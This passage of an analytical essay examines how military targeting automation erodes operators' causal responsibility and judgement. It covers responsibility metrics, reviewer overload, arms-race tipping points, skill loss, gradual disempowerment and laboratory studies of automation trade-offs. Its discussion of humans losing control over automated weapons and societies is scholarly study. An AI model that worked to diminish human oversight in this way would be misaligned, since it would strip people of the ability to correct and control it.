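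However, whether the curve steepens as overrides become rarer depends on the scale used for the override rate. If an operator's override rate halves each year, the measure falls by 0.25 when the rate drops from 20% to 10%, by 0.18 when it drops from 10% to 5%, and by 0.12 at the next halving. Plotted by year, the same curve flattens. Neither scale is more correct, so the shape of the curve alone cannot show that operators lose their influence abruptly.

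### A weapon whose operator has the final word

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to an imaginary weapon that scans an area and detects everything in it. Each entity is either a target or "noise", meaning something that resembles a target but should not be attacked. The weapon labels each entity as one or the other. The operator, who has separate information, then decides whether to attack and can overrule either label.

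Douer and Meyer estimate how often the two will agree using signal detection theory, a standard method for describing how well an observer can distinguish two overlapping categories. For example, armoured vehicles may give higher readings on a heat sensor than lorries on average, but some lorries run hot. The observer's sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, an observer with a d′ of 1 classifies about 69% of entities correctly, and one with a d′ of 2.3 about 87%.

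The threshold is the reading above which the observer treats something as a target. The best threshold depends on how common targets are and how bad each kind of mistake would be, so an observer who particularly fears killing civilians will set it higher. In the main calculation, one entity in five is a target.

The operator in the model is rational and knows how well the machine distinguishes targets from noise. They need less evidence of their own to attack when the machine labels something a target, and more when the machine labels it noise. The better the machine, the further apart these two evidence thresholds should be, and the more closely the operator's decisions follow the labels.

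When the operator and the machine's designers value the possible outcomes in the same way, the operator's share depends mainly on their relative sensitivity:

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost all |
| About equal, both poor | 60–80% |
| About equal, both good | 40–60% |
| More than twice | Below 20% |
| More than three times | Close to zero |

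All of these operators can overrule the machine on every entity. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people hold major functions, and that simply demanding a person in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They expect future weapons to distinguish combatants from civilians better than people do. The model doesn't establish this, but if they are right, shares like those in the last two rows would become common.

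The decline is smooth, but most of it happens as the machine's sensitivity rises from a third of the operator's to three times the operator's. An army might cross that range through software updates without changing the officer's job or place in the loop.

The operator's share can also recover without any change in the sensitivity of the operator or the machine. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 10% if both require similarly strong evidence before attacking. It rises to between 40% and 50% if one requires evidence more than ten times as strong as the other does. For example, an officer who considers civilian deaths far worse than the designers did has good reason to disregard some of the machine's advice, even if the machine is much better at recognising vehicles.

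If time is not a constraint, the model gives the same score to an officer who must approve each attack and one who can only stop it, because both have the same information and make the final decision. But people's role seems to affect how they behave. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, tested 400 people on a detection task with automated help. Participants tended to contribute less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it only advised them. So an army that moves its officers from approving attacks to supervising them could reduce how much of the outcome they determine, even if their powers and information stay the same.

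### The list or everyone screened

The score also depends on which decisions an analyst counts. Suppose a machine screens 1,000 people and nominates 10 for attack. An officer reviews the list, rejects one name and approves the other nine, but never sees the 990 people the machine passed over.

If the analyst counts only the ten people on the list, the machine has labelled all of them as targets, so the label doesn't help predict which of them the officer will reject, and Resp is 1. If the analyst counts all 1,000 people, the uncertainty about whether the force attacks a given person is 0.074 bits. The officer's choice among the ten accounts for 0.0047 bits of this, so Resp is about 0.06.

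Both calculations are correct, but the first shows who chose among the nominated people, while the second shows who determined which of the people screened would be attacked. For the nine who were attacked, both the machine's nomination and the officer's approval mattered. Davidovic's argument about data fusion concerns the second question.

The score for the list alone is a poor warning sign. It is 1 whether the officer rejects one name in ten or five, and if the officer rejects none, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Counting everyone the machine screened doesn't give a stable number either. If it had screened a million people to produce the same list, the officer's share would be about 0.03. A reported share therefore means little unless we know which population the analyst counted. An army that records only nominated targets cannot calculate the share for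 everyone screened.

### Agreement is not necessarily a loss of agency

A high score doesn't show that the operator exercised good judgement, since an officer who decided by tossing a coin would score 1.

A low score can be just as misleading. Suppose an officer and the software examine the same drone image equally well and apply the same standard. They will always agree, so Resp is 0, even if the officer decides before looking at the label. The formula measures how closely two sets of decisions match, not whether one side is following the other. Douer and Meyer's weapon example avoids this problem by assuming that the operator and the machine observe uncorrelated properties, such as a vehicle's appearance and its electromagnetic emissions. That assumption fails when officers review the same video as the software.

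Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that they set out to measure only the operator's *unique* causal contribution, and that an officer who always matches the labels makes none. But such an officer may still have informed judgement and the ability to intervene.

Those other components matter most when the machine makes a rare mistake. Suppose the machine in the earlier example, with equal numbers of each label, is wrong one time in a thousand and the officer catches every error. The officer's share is about 0.01, even though none of those errors would be corrected without the officer. Each overruled label also counts equally in the score, whether the correction saves a family or an empty lorry.

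A later paper partly answers this objection. Resp(Z) describes an average over many decisions, so investigators cannot calculate it for a single attack. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures for single events. The first requires three estimates of the probability that an entity is a target: one based on the machine's label, one based on what the operator observed, and one that combines the two correctly. The operator's share of the information is then:

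D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, operator)]

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the operator's own observations don't change the machine's estimate, the share is 0. The second measure scores how reasonable the operator's action was, given the combined estimate and how bad each mistake would be. The best available action scores 1.

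In Douer and Meyer's example, a warning system raises an alert that by itself implies a 72% chance of a real signal, while the operator's own reading implies only a 1% chance. Combining them gives 8%, so the operator's share of the information is 79%, and rejecting the alert scores 1 for reasonableness. The decision is still reasonable even though the alert turns out to be correct, because the operator could expect to be wrong in 8% of such cases.

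The same formula can distinguish informed agreement from copying. To vary their example, suppose the operator's own reading implies a 95% chance of a real signal. Combining that reading with the alert raises the probability to 99.5%, and the operator's share is about 75%, even though the operator does what the machine recommended. An operator who had only the alert would have a share of 0%.

This is an improvement, but investigators would have to know what the operator saw. The calculation also assumes that the operator combined the evidence correctly. An officer who watched the video and then followed the label would get the same 75% as one who thought carefully about it.

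The original model also has practical limits. It requires probabilities that stay constant and a record long enough to reveal them. The weapon example also requires a rational operator who knows the machine's error rates. During a war, neither requirement may hold for long. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the model, calls its analysis an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

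### Predicted, measured and felt shares

Real operators may trust a machine too much or too little. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Students saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it belonged to the intact items, which were mostly shorter, or the defective ones, which were mostly longer. A red or green square showed the machine's classification.

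The researchers controlled the students' sensitivity by changing how much the two groups overlapped in length. Each student made 100 decisions with a weaker machine and 100 with a stronger one, and learned after every decision whether it was correct. The first 50 with each machine were practice.

| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
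| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except in the second row, where students with poor information kept almost four times the share of the outcome they should have. They noticed that the machine was good but overestimated their own ability. Their larger share made their decisions worse, with a combined sensitivity of 2.0 compared with the machine's 2.3. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and copying the coloured square.

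In a second experiment with 30 students, the measured human share was again higher than the model predicted, at 43% rather than 12%. These students also used an equally sensitive machine that caught nearly every defect but wrongly flagged 65% of intact items. The model predicted that they would rely on this machine much less, raising their share to 73%. They did rely on it much less, and their measured share was 85%. This supports a less obvious implication of the model, that people should keep more of the decision when a capable machine is set up with different priorities from their own.

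An army that wants its officers to determine more of the outcome could therefore give them an independent source of information, such as a second camera or a scout's report. This would let them contribute more without making the decisions worse. The army shouldn't just encourage them to disagree more often, because with poor evidence they might reject good advice and approve bad targets.

The students also rated how much they had relied on each machine. Across the six experimental conditions, the average felt share had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured share. But six averages from very different conditions are weak evidence that an individual can judge their own contribution. The students' opinion of the machine's ability explained more of their ratings than their measured contribution did. The students also had immediate feedback, whereas an officer who approves targets may never learn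 which were mistakes, so the officer's sense of agency could be much less accurate.

Douer and Meyer suggest that operators who correctly sense they make little difference may react in opposite ways. Some may interfere more than they should to feel involved, and others may lose the motivation to act when they are needed. The first group would have a higher measured share of the outcome than the second, although both might perform badly.

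### Other measures and changing conditions

Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of causal contribution, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. In a model by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which Douer and Meyer discuss, a person's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make this person's action decisive. If five officers vote unanimously to attack and a majority is enough, two of the others would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each officer's responsibility is 1/3.

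If a weapon requires an officer's approval to attack, the officer is already decisive, so N is 0 and the officer scores 1 for every approved attack. On Douer and Meyer's measure, an officer who approves every nomination scores 0 when the analyst counts everyone the machine screened. The officer could have prevented each attack but had no effect on the overall pattern of attacks. Douer and Meyer consider the older model unsuitable for designing systems because it applies to a known set of actions, while a designer needs an average over events that haven't happened yet.

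Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that existing methods of attributing responsibility, including those based on actual causality, tend to put disproportionate blame on whoever contributed more to an outcome. Most work on groups of agents treats responsibility as all or nothing, so Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, offer several ways to measure the amount of responsibility. Ordinary observers may not divide responsibility by contribution at all. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a human to be more of a cause of the outcome, and more to blame, than an AI even when the two had swapped roles.

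The assumption of stable conditions matters most for the question of a threshold, because operators learn, get tired and change how much they trust a machine. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at different times to see whether it settles. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, instead build a model in which the operator's and the machine's abilities can change during a task. They find that a machine needs high sensitivity to influence people much, but even then it is unlikely to sway an operator who is also highly sensitive. Operators' share can therefore depend heavily on how alert they stay, and Saad and Meyer warn that fatigue can create a "Responsibility Cliff".

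The earlier results give a rough idea of the size of such a fall. An officer who begins a night shift as sensitive as a good machine would have a share of 40–60%. If fatigue reduced the officer's sensitivity to less than half the machine's, the share would drop below 20%. The drop could be sharp if it happened within an hour, but it would not be a tipping point if the officer recovered after sleep. The estimate assumes that tired officers realise they are tired and rely more on the machine. Officers who overestimate themselves, as the students did, might keep much of their share while their decisions got worse.

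## How a gradual shift could become abrupt or hard to reverse

An army's loss of judgement may be harder to reverse than one officer's fatigue. Software could propose more targets than officers can check, rivals could gain an advantage by skipping the checks, or the people who know how to check could leave. The worked cases below use invented numbers to show how each might turn steady automation into a sudden or lasting loss of operator agency.

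### More targets than reviewers can check

Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers, and each needs 30 minutes to review a nominated target properly. They can review 20 targets an hour. Increasing the software's nominations from five to 20 an hour has no visible effect, because every target still gets 30 minutes. Beyond 20, either a backlog grows or the reviewers spend less time on each target. To avoid a backlog, they would have to cut each review to 3 minutes at 200 nominations an hour, and to 20 seconds at 1,800.

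The time per review falls fastest just after the reviewers reach capacity. An increase from 20 to 40 nominations an hour shortens each review by 15 minutes, while an increase from 180 to 200 shortens it by only 20 seconds.

To see how this affects errors, suppose the earlier invented curve for noticing a mislabelled lorry applies here, but with time in minutes instead of seconds. A 30-minute review then catches 95% of errors. Suppose also that one nomination in ten is wrong.

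| Nominations per hour | Time per target | Share of errors caught | Errors caught per hour | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 minutes | 95% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 15 minutes | 78% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 3 minutes | 26% | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| 1,800 | 20 seconds | 3% | 5.9 | 174.1 |

Ten times as many nominations lead to about 150 times as many missed errors. On this curve, the ten reviewers can catch at most six errors an hour, however they divide their time, unless they can tell in advance which nominations look doubtful.

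If a commander instead insists on 30 minutes per target, a single hour at 200 nominations leaves 180 waiting. If the rate then falls to 18 an hour, the reviewers can clear only two extra targets an hour and need 90 hours to catch up, by which time most of the vehicles will have moved. So a short surge can create a days-long backlog in a headquarters that was already nearly at capacity. It isn't a tipping point, though, because the commander can discard the old nominations and give each new one 30 minutes again.

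Commanders can also prevent the overload by capping nominations or adding reviewers. Keeping the full review at 200 nominations an hour would take 100 reviewers, which a large army could probably find. At 1,800 an hour, it would take 900. A cap requires fewer reviewers but leaves most of the software's nominations unused, and a commander who is losing a battle may not accept that.

A legal minimum decision time would make it harder to give way to pressure for speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, so that the operator does not become a rubber stamp. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. Five seconds might help somebody supervising an armed drone. But ten reviewers could spend five seconds on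 each of 7,200 targets an hour, so a similar rule would place almost no constraint on the headquarters in the example. Commanders would also be most tempted to waive it when the most targets were being nominated.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes mandatory human checkpoints when an operation reaches set levels of escalation, along with decision logs that others can audit. If the number of reviewers is fixed, the checkpoints protect the most serious decisions, but other decisions get less attention or have to wait. That may still be the best use of the available reviewers.

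Journalists have reported that Israeli officers approved some targets in Gaza in about 20 seconds. The officers may have been overloaded, with too many targets to review carefully, or their commanders may have thought 20 seconds was enough. Showing that overload was the cause would require records of how review times changed as more targets were nominated.

### Pressure to keep up with faster rivals

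A commander may be reluctant to cap nominations if the enemy has no cap. *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001) predicted that this kind of pressure would take control away from people even if no army intended to give it up. Adams argued that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. Radar had already begun the process, since crews could fire at ships and aircraft they saw only as marks on a screen. Adams attributed the loss of control mainly to automated information systems, which is an early version of Davidovic's worry about data fusion.

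The US Joint Chiefs of Staff maintained that technology could equip soldiers but not replace them. Adams replied that computers were nowhere near their theoretical limits. He suggested that future generations might consider tactical warfare "properly the business of machines", a line that Air & Space Forces Magazine later quoted.

Some of the plans that Adams cited were far too optimistic. In 2000, a US Senate committee wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to operate without people on board within 15 years, and the army came nowhere near that. *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030* (Herr, 2015) points out that earlier analysts had exaggerated when they predicted that people would become obsolete in war. Slow progress suggests that the pressure had to overcome a good deal of technical difficulty, but it doesn't refute the argument about pressure.

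Adams describes a trend without a threshold. Rivalry between armies could create one. Suppose an army that drops human review of targets gains 1 + 10*x*, where *x* is the share of its rivals that have already dropped it. The 1 is the benefit of being faster than an enemy who still reviews targets, and the 10*x* is the benefit of no longer being slower than the rest. Dropping review also costs 4 in extra errors. It pays when:

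1 + 10*x* > 4, or *x* > 0.3

Suppose an army has ten rivals. Dropping human review would lose it 4, but gain it 3 if two rivals have already dropped review, or 5 if four have. It would therefore keep review in the first case and drop it in the second. Dropping it increases the pressure on every army that still has reviewers, so the change reinforces itself, as a tipping point requires. If the remaining armies are all alike, they all drop review too.

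A gradual change can set this off. Suppose two of the ten rivals have dropped review, and better software is slowly reducing the harm from errors. As the harm falls from 4 to 3, no other army drops review. Just below 3, dropping review becomes the better choice for every army that still has it, all at once. The armies may be no better off afterwards, because none is faster than the others and each still makes the extra errors.

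Chen Hanghui of China's Army Command College, quoted by Scharre in *Hyperwar*, predicts that combat will accelerate until it reaches a "singularity", where the human brain can no longer follow events and people must give most decisions to machines. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese-language sources, found that writers who held this view expected commanders to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". After AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, influential strategists in the People's Liberation Army took the result as evidence that machines could help to plan a war.

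Kania found no consensus in the Chinese military, and some writers there warned that AI was not all-powerful. The military's command culture could encourage or discourage automation. Senior officers are reluctant to delegate and sometimes bypass the officers below them to direct units themselves. They might welcome machines that let them rely less on subordinates they don't trust. But they also answer to the Communist Party, which may not tolerate a system that challenges its authority. Kania mentions two chatbots that the Chinese company Tencent shut down after they criticised the party.

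People would lose the ability to keep up with combat at different times for different tasks, rather than everywhere at once as the word "singularity" suggests, because some tasks move much faster than others. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) warns that shrinking reaction times could turn people in or on the loop into liabilities, and for some missile defences this is already true. But moving a brigade still takes hours or days, and if a missile needs an hour to reach its target, skipping a ten-minute review shortens the attack by only about 14%. Scharre thinks the whole battlefield would probably shift beyond human control gradually, over decades.

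*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) connects the race for speed with the risk of unintended war. It quotes Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events moved faster than human reactions. But Work added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete. The 10*x* represents this reasoning.

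Altmann and Sauer also describe how people could lose control within a single crisis. In their example, two swarms of armed drones are close together, and each side's software has to respond to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second. One program mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and counter-attacks. The other side's program responds, and the fighting escalates before anyone can check what happened. They compare this with Cold War false alarms, when people had time to check because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

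Their evidence for runaway interactions comes from commerce. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. Computerised trading also played an essential part in the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010, until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority can impose circuit breakers on two states in a crisis the way an exchange can on all its traders.

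These cases show that programs can escalate in ways their owners didn't intend, but they don't show that armies would allow it. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that armed forces have a reason to keep people in the decision chain, because friendly fire could otherwise happen too fast for anyone to stop. They also say that the escalation they describe would not occur against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

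The model's main weakness is that errors may do far more harm than the assumed value of 4. An army that destroys its own aircraft, or cannot stop its drones after a ceasefire, could lose a war because it acted too fast. If the harm is 12, an army never benefits from dropping review, because the largest possible gain is 11. If half of the armies put the harm at 12 and the rest put it at 4, the shift stops once about half of them have dropped review.

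States may hold back from automating nuclear weapons because errors would do too much harm. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the United States, China, Britain and France have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of these weapons. Horowitz also observes that armed forces are often conservative about new capabilities, and that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear strike have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. This restraint is real, but it applies to the weapons for which a mistake would be worst, so it is weaker evidence of how states will treat other weapons, such as drones.

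Officials have described the incentive for armies to drop human review when their rivals do, but a chain of armies doing so for that reason remains theoretical. Armies may also remove human approval for reasons unrelated to whether their rivals keep it, such as jamming that cuts the link to a drone.

### Losing the people who could restore review

An army that regrets dropping review may find that its reviewers have retired or moved to other jobs. Suppose it now costs 2 to recruit and train replacements. Restoring review avoids the 4 in errors, but the army pays this 2 and gives up the 1 + 10*x* it gained from speed. Restoring review therefore pays only when:

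4 − 2 > 1 + 10*x*, or *x* < 0.1

The army dropped review when *x* rose above 0.3, but it won't restore it until *x* falls below 0.1. Between those values, what an army does depends on its past:

| Share of rivals without review | Army that still has reviewers | Army that has lost them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Keeps review | Restores review |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | Keeps review | Goes without |
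| Above 0.3 | Drops review | Goes without |

Engineers call this kind of dependence on the past hysteresis. Suppose a war pushes *x* from 0.2 to 0.4, and every army drops review. If a treaty later led most armies to restore review and brought *x* back to 0.2, the rest would still not have enough reason to follow.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money to rebuilding a staff of analysts. Suppose an experienced analyst can train two newcomers a year, each of whom can then do the same. A brigade that cuts its analysts from ten to five can be back at full strength within a year. If it cuts them to one, it will have three after a year and nine after two, and will need part of a third year to reach ten. If it cuts them to none, it can't train replacements without outside help. A commander who is short of trained analysts also can't use the simplest remedy for overload, which is to add reviewers.

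Human skills could start to decline before machines are ready to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect machines to take over a task, employers and workers have less reason to invest in the skills it requires. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more likely and more necessary. The paper is about the economy, but a young soldier deciding whether to spend years learning to interpret drone video would face the same incentives.

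A military example is the Soviet early-warning system, which in 1983 reported incoming American nuclear missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Horowitz warns that countries that trusted an AI warning system completely might reduce the number of watch officers or remove them altogether, which could leave no one to question a false alarm. Even if the officers stayed, they could become so confident in the system that they stopped looking for its mistakes.

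In the second case, staff numbers would not show the loss. Experience may partly protect officers against this. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI and data strategy for a US Army project office, suggests in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that an inexperienced leader may defer to a machine more than "an old hand who damn well knows better". If so, an army that replaced its veterans with newcomers could lose judgement even if it kept every post filled.

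The model may overstate how permanent the loss is, because it assumes that the benefits of restoring review must cover the cost immediately. Suppose the cost of 2 is paid once and the other figures are annual. When *x* is 0.2, review avoids 4 in errors and gives up 3 in speed, a net gain of 1 a year, so the army would recover the cost in two years. It would be stuck only if it couldn't wait that long, perhaps because it was at war, or if it had nobody left to teach review.

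Militaries can also maintain a skill by practising without the software, or restore one they have lost. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars after satellites made it seem unnecessary, then reintroduced the subject in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. Teaching a well-documented technique is probably easier than rebuilding a team that knows how a particular enemy behaves, but the example shows that a military can restore a lost skill before a disaster makes it necessary. Irreversible skill loss among people who review targets has so far appeared only in a model.

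### Armies that need fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues consider a much larger loss, that of human influence over governments, economies and cultures. They argue that these systems serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to function. As machines take over the work, people could lose their influence in small steps, without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

A government that relies on human soldiers and police can't do too much harm to the population they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints, and competition between states would encourage governments to adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be effectively irreversible, partly because a government with such tools might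 be able to predict and suppress the unrest that would otherwise force it to change.

An army could lose this kind of influence even if its operators kept their power over individual attacks. Suppose it replaces 10,000 infantry with drones, then employs 100 experienced officers and gives them half an hour to review each target. The officers would have a great deal of agency, but a government that wanted to use the army against its own citizens would need the cooperation of 100 people instead of 10,000.

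Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out most of the conflict and organised resistance that new technologies have provoked in the past. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016) that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

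The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it. They answer that people might not, because companies that profit from automation could use their wealth to influence both the state and public opinion. But they say little about how resistance might succeed. In the model of competing armies, public opposition could add a penalty for dropping review that grows as more armies drop it. A penalty of 10*x* would cancel the competitive pressure completely, and no army would have a reason to follow the others.

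The change could still be abrupt if people resist military automation. Jedlička expects that merely anticipating very advanced AI could cause abrupt social and political shifts, and that some trends could reverse. A public backlash might suddenly halt military automation, even after a race for speed had accelerated it.

The wider claim also relies heavily on analogy. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and so can act more independently of them. That supports the idea that people have influence over a government that depends on them, but it concerns taxes rather than soldiers, and many oil states still need large armies. Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), questions whether armies can do without people as some businesses might. Most of AI's impressive applications have been commercial, and the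 conditions that make them viable may not hold in war. A retailer can learn from millions of similar purchases, but an army has few comparable battles to learn from and faces an enemy trying to deceive it.

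## Laboratory experiments on operators' performance, felt control and deference

Because battles are rare and hard to measure, much of the evidence on how automation affects operators comes from laboratories. Participants fly simulated aircraft, run simulated power plants or classify pictures of warplanes as friendly or enemy, while experimenters vary what the machine does. This lets researchers test the components of agency separately.

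### Taking over when the machine fails

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, a trade-off they named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve results and lighten operators' work as long as the machine functions, but leave them less able to cope when it stops or makes a mistake.

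Most of the same team tested this idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so the team ranked each experiment's conditions twice, once from least to most automated and once by how well people did. They treated two conditions as tied if the difference in performance was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, which is +1 if every step towards more automation came with a better result, −1 if every step came with a worse one, and 0 if there was no consistent trend.

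| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that operators report | 12 | −0.24 |

The results behind these averages varied considerably. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, five pointed to a loss with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

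In six of the 18 experiments, the less automated version only helped people gather and analyse information, while the more automated one also helped them choose an action or chose it for them. In these six, the degree of automation had a higher correlation with routine performance, at +0.68, and a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure. The team called the step from analysis to choice a "critical boundary". They suggested that people who choose an action themselves understand the situation better and can use that understanding when the machine fails.

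For the armoured vehicle on the valley road, the boundary would lie between software that labels the vehicle and software that recommends attacking it. An officer who approves targets that software has nominated is already past that boundary, despite being in the loop.

This is the strongest laboratory hint that the ability to take over drops sharply at a particular stage of automation, because it identifies the stage and offers a reason for the drop. But the figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured people's performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and Manzey and Onnasch worked on both of them and on the meta-analysis. The other seven experiments that measured this have an average correlation of about −0.17.

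Kendall's tau also measures how consistently results got worse, not by how much. Suppose that in one experiment, operators who lose an aid with low, medium or high automation then handle 90, 88 or 50 faults out of 100, and that in another they handle 90, 70 or 50. If every difference is statistically significant, tau is −1 in both experiments, although only the first contains a sharp drop. A correlation close to −1 therefore can't show that agency drops sharply at the boundary.

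The team also found the boundary after the fact, while looking for factors that might explain why the trade-off was stronger in some experiments. Participants' experience, the number of tasks they did at once and the design of the display made no clear difference. Checking several factors in a small set of studies creates a fair chance of finding one that seems to matter. The team concluded, fairly cautiously, that every increase in automation seems to add some risk, and that designers who worry about failures should keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

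One of the two experiments behind the −0.90 contains a step. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, compared three aids for supervising a process and a version with no aid. Difficulties in returning to manual work emerged with the most automated aid. The correlation of −0.82 fits this pattern, since tau takes that value when two of three conditions tie and the third is worse. However, a tie may hide a loss too small for the experiment to detect, and three aids are too few to show whether the loss begins at a particular level of automation or just speeds up there.

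Handing the final action to a machine may also affect operators' performance. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared two ways of dividing a weapon-release task between pilot and computer. In one, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled the release. In the other, the computer did everything. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final release, which the paper takes as a reason to leave it with them. The result suggests that a last manual step can keep people alert, but it doesn't show that they would notice a wrongly identified target, which is the error that matters most to an officer approving a target list.

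### Do professionals lose as much?

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only four experiments included anyone else. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that results from people with a few hours of practice on a simplified task are weak evidence about professionals who run complex systems. They accept that the trade-off may hold for simple work, but the four experiments that included non-students had very different results.

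Airline pilots in a full simulator performed better with more automation. Air-traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, including their performance after a failure. Active-duty military personnel working through futuristic scenarios also showed no effect. In a fourth experiment, military personnel working outside their own speciality performed worse with more automation, even when it functioned properly. None of the four experiments shows professionals losing the ability to take over from automation, but only the air-traffic control experiment tested that ability.

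Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that an ordered scale of automation levels describes real workplaces. Several airlines defined such levels in their policies for pilots, then dropped the definitions because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

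*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, where licensed crews carried out realistic procedures. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The crews' workload did not change as predicted, and they handled failures no worse with more automation.

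Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The automation was software that guided crews through procedures, and it worked throughout; the fault was a stuck valve in the plant. Working software that helps people manage faults might well improve how they handle one like this. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were, and someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

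The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss. A simple comparison of the same eight crews under two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were larger than about 1.2 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

The reply seems right about what the experiment can prove, but the kind of failure that Jamieson and Skraaning studied is relevant to war. A damaged camera or an enemy decoy may mislead software that nominates targets, even when the software works as designed. Whether automation makes officers better or worse at noticing such errors is a different question from whether they could do the job with the software switched off. Wickens and colleagues fairly describe the effect in complex settings as an open question.

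Real failures may also be harder to handle than staged ones. Participants who see several failures in one afternoon learn to expect them, but an officer might see the software make its first serious mistake after months of good advice.

### Felt control in a cockpit and at a joystick

Operators who can no longer take over may not feel that anything has changed. The simplest way to measure people's sense of agency is to ask them, but their answers can be unreliable, so psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. The delay between a movement and its effect seems shorter to people when they move deliberately than when the movement is involuntary. A longer estimate of the delay therefore suggests a weaker sense of agency.

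Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. Participants watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in the way. The computer always detected the conflict, but the rest of the work varied:

| Version | Chooses a new heading | Sets the heading | Engages the command |
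|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic choice | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic choice and setting | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Participants then received a message indicating whether the conflict was over. It came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command, and they estimated the delay. After nine trials with each version, they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With each step towards full automation, their estimates got longer and their ratings fell. For the average participant, the two measures had a correlation of −0.84.

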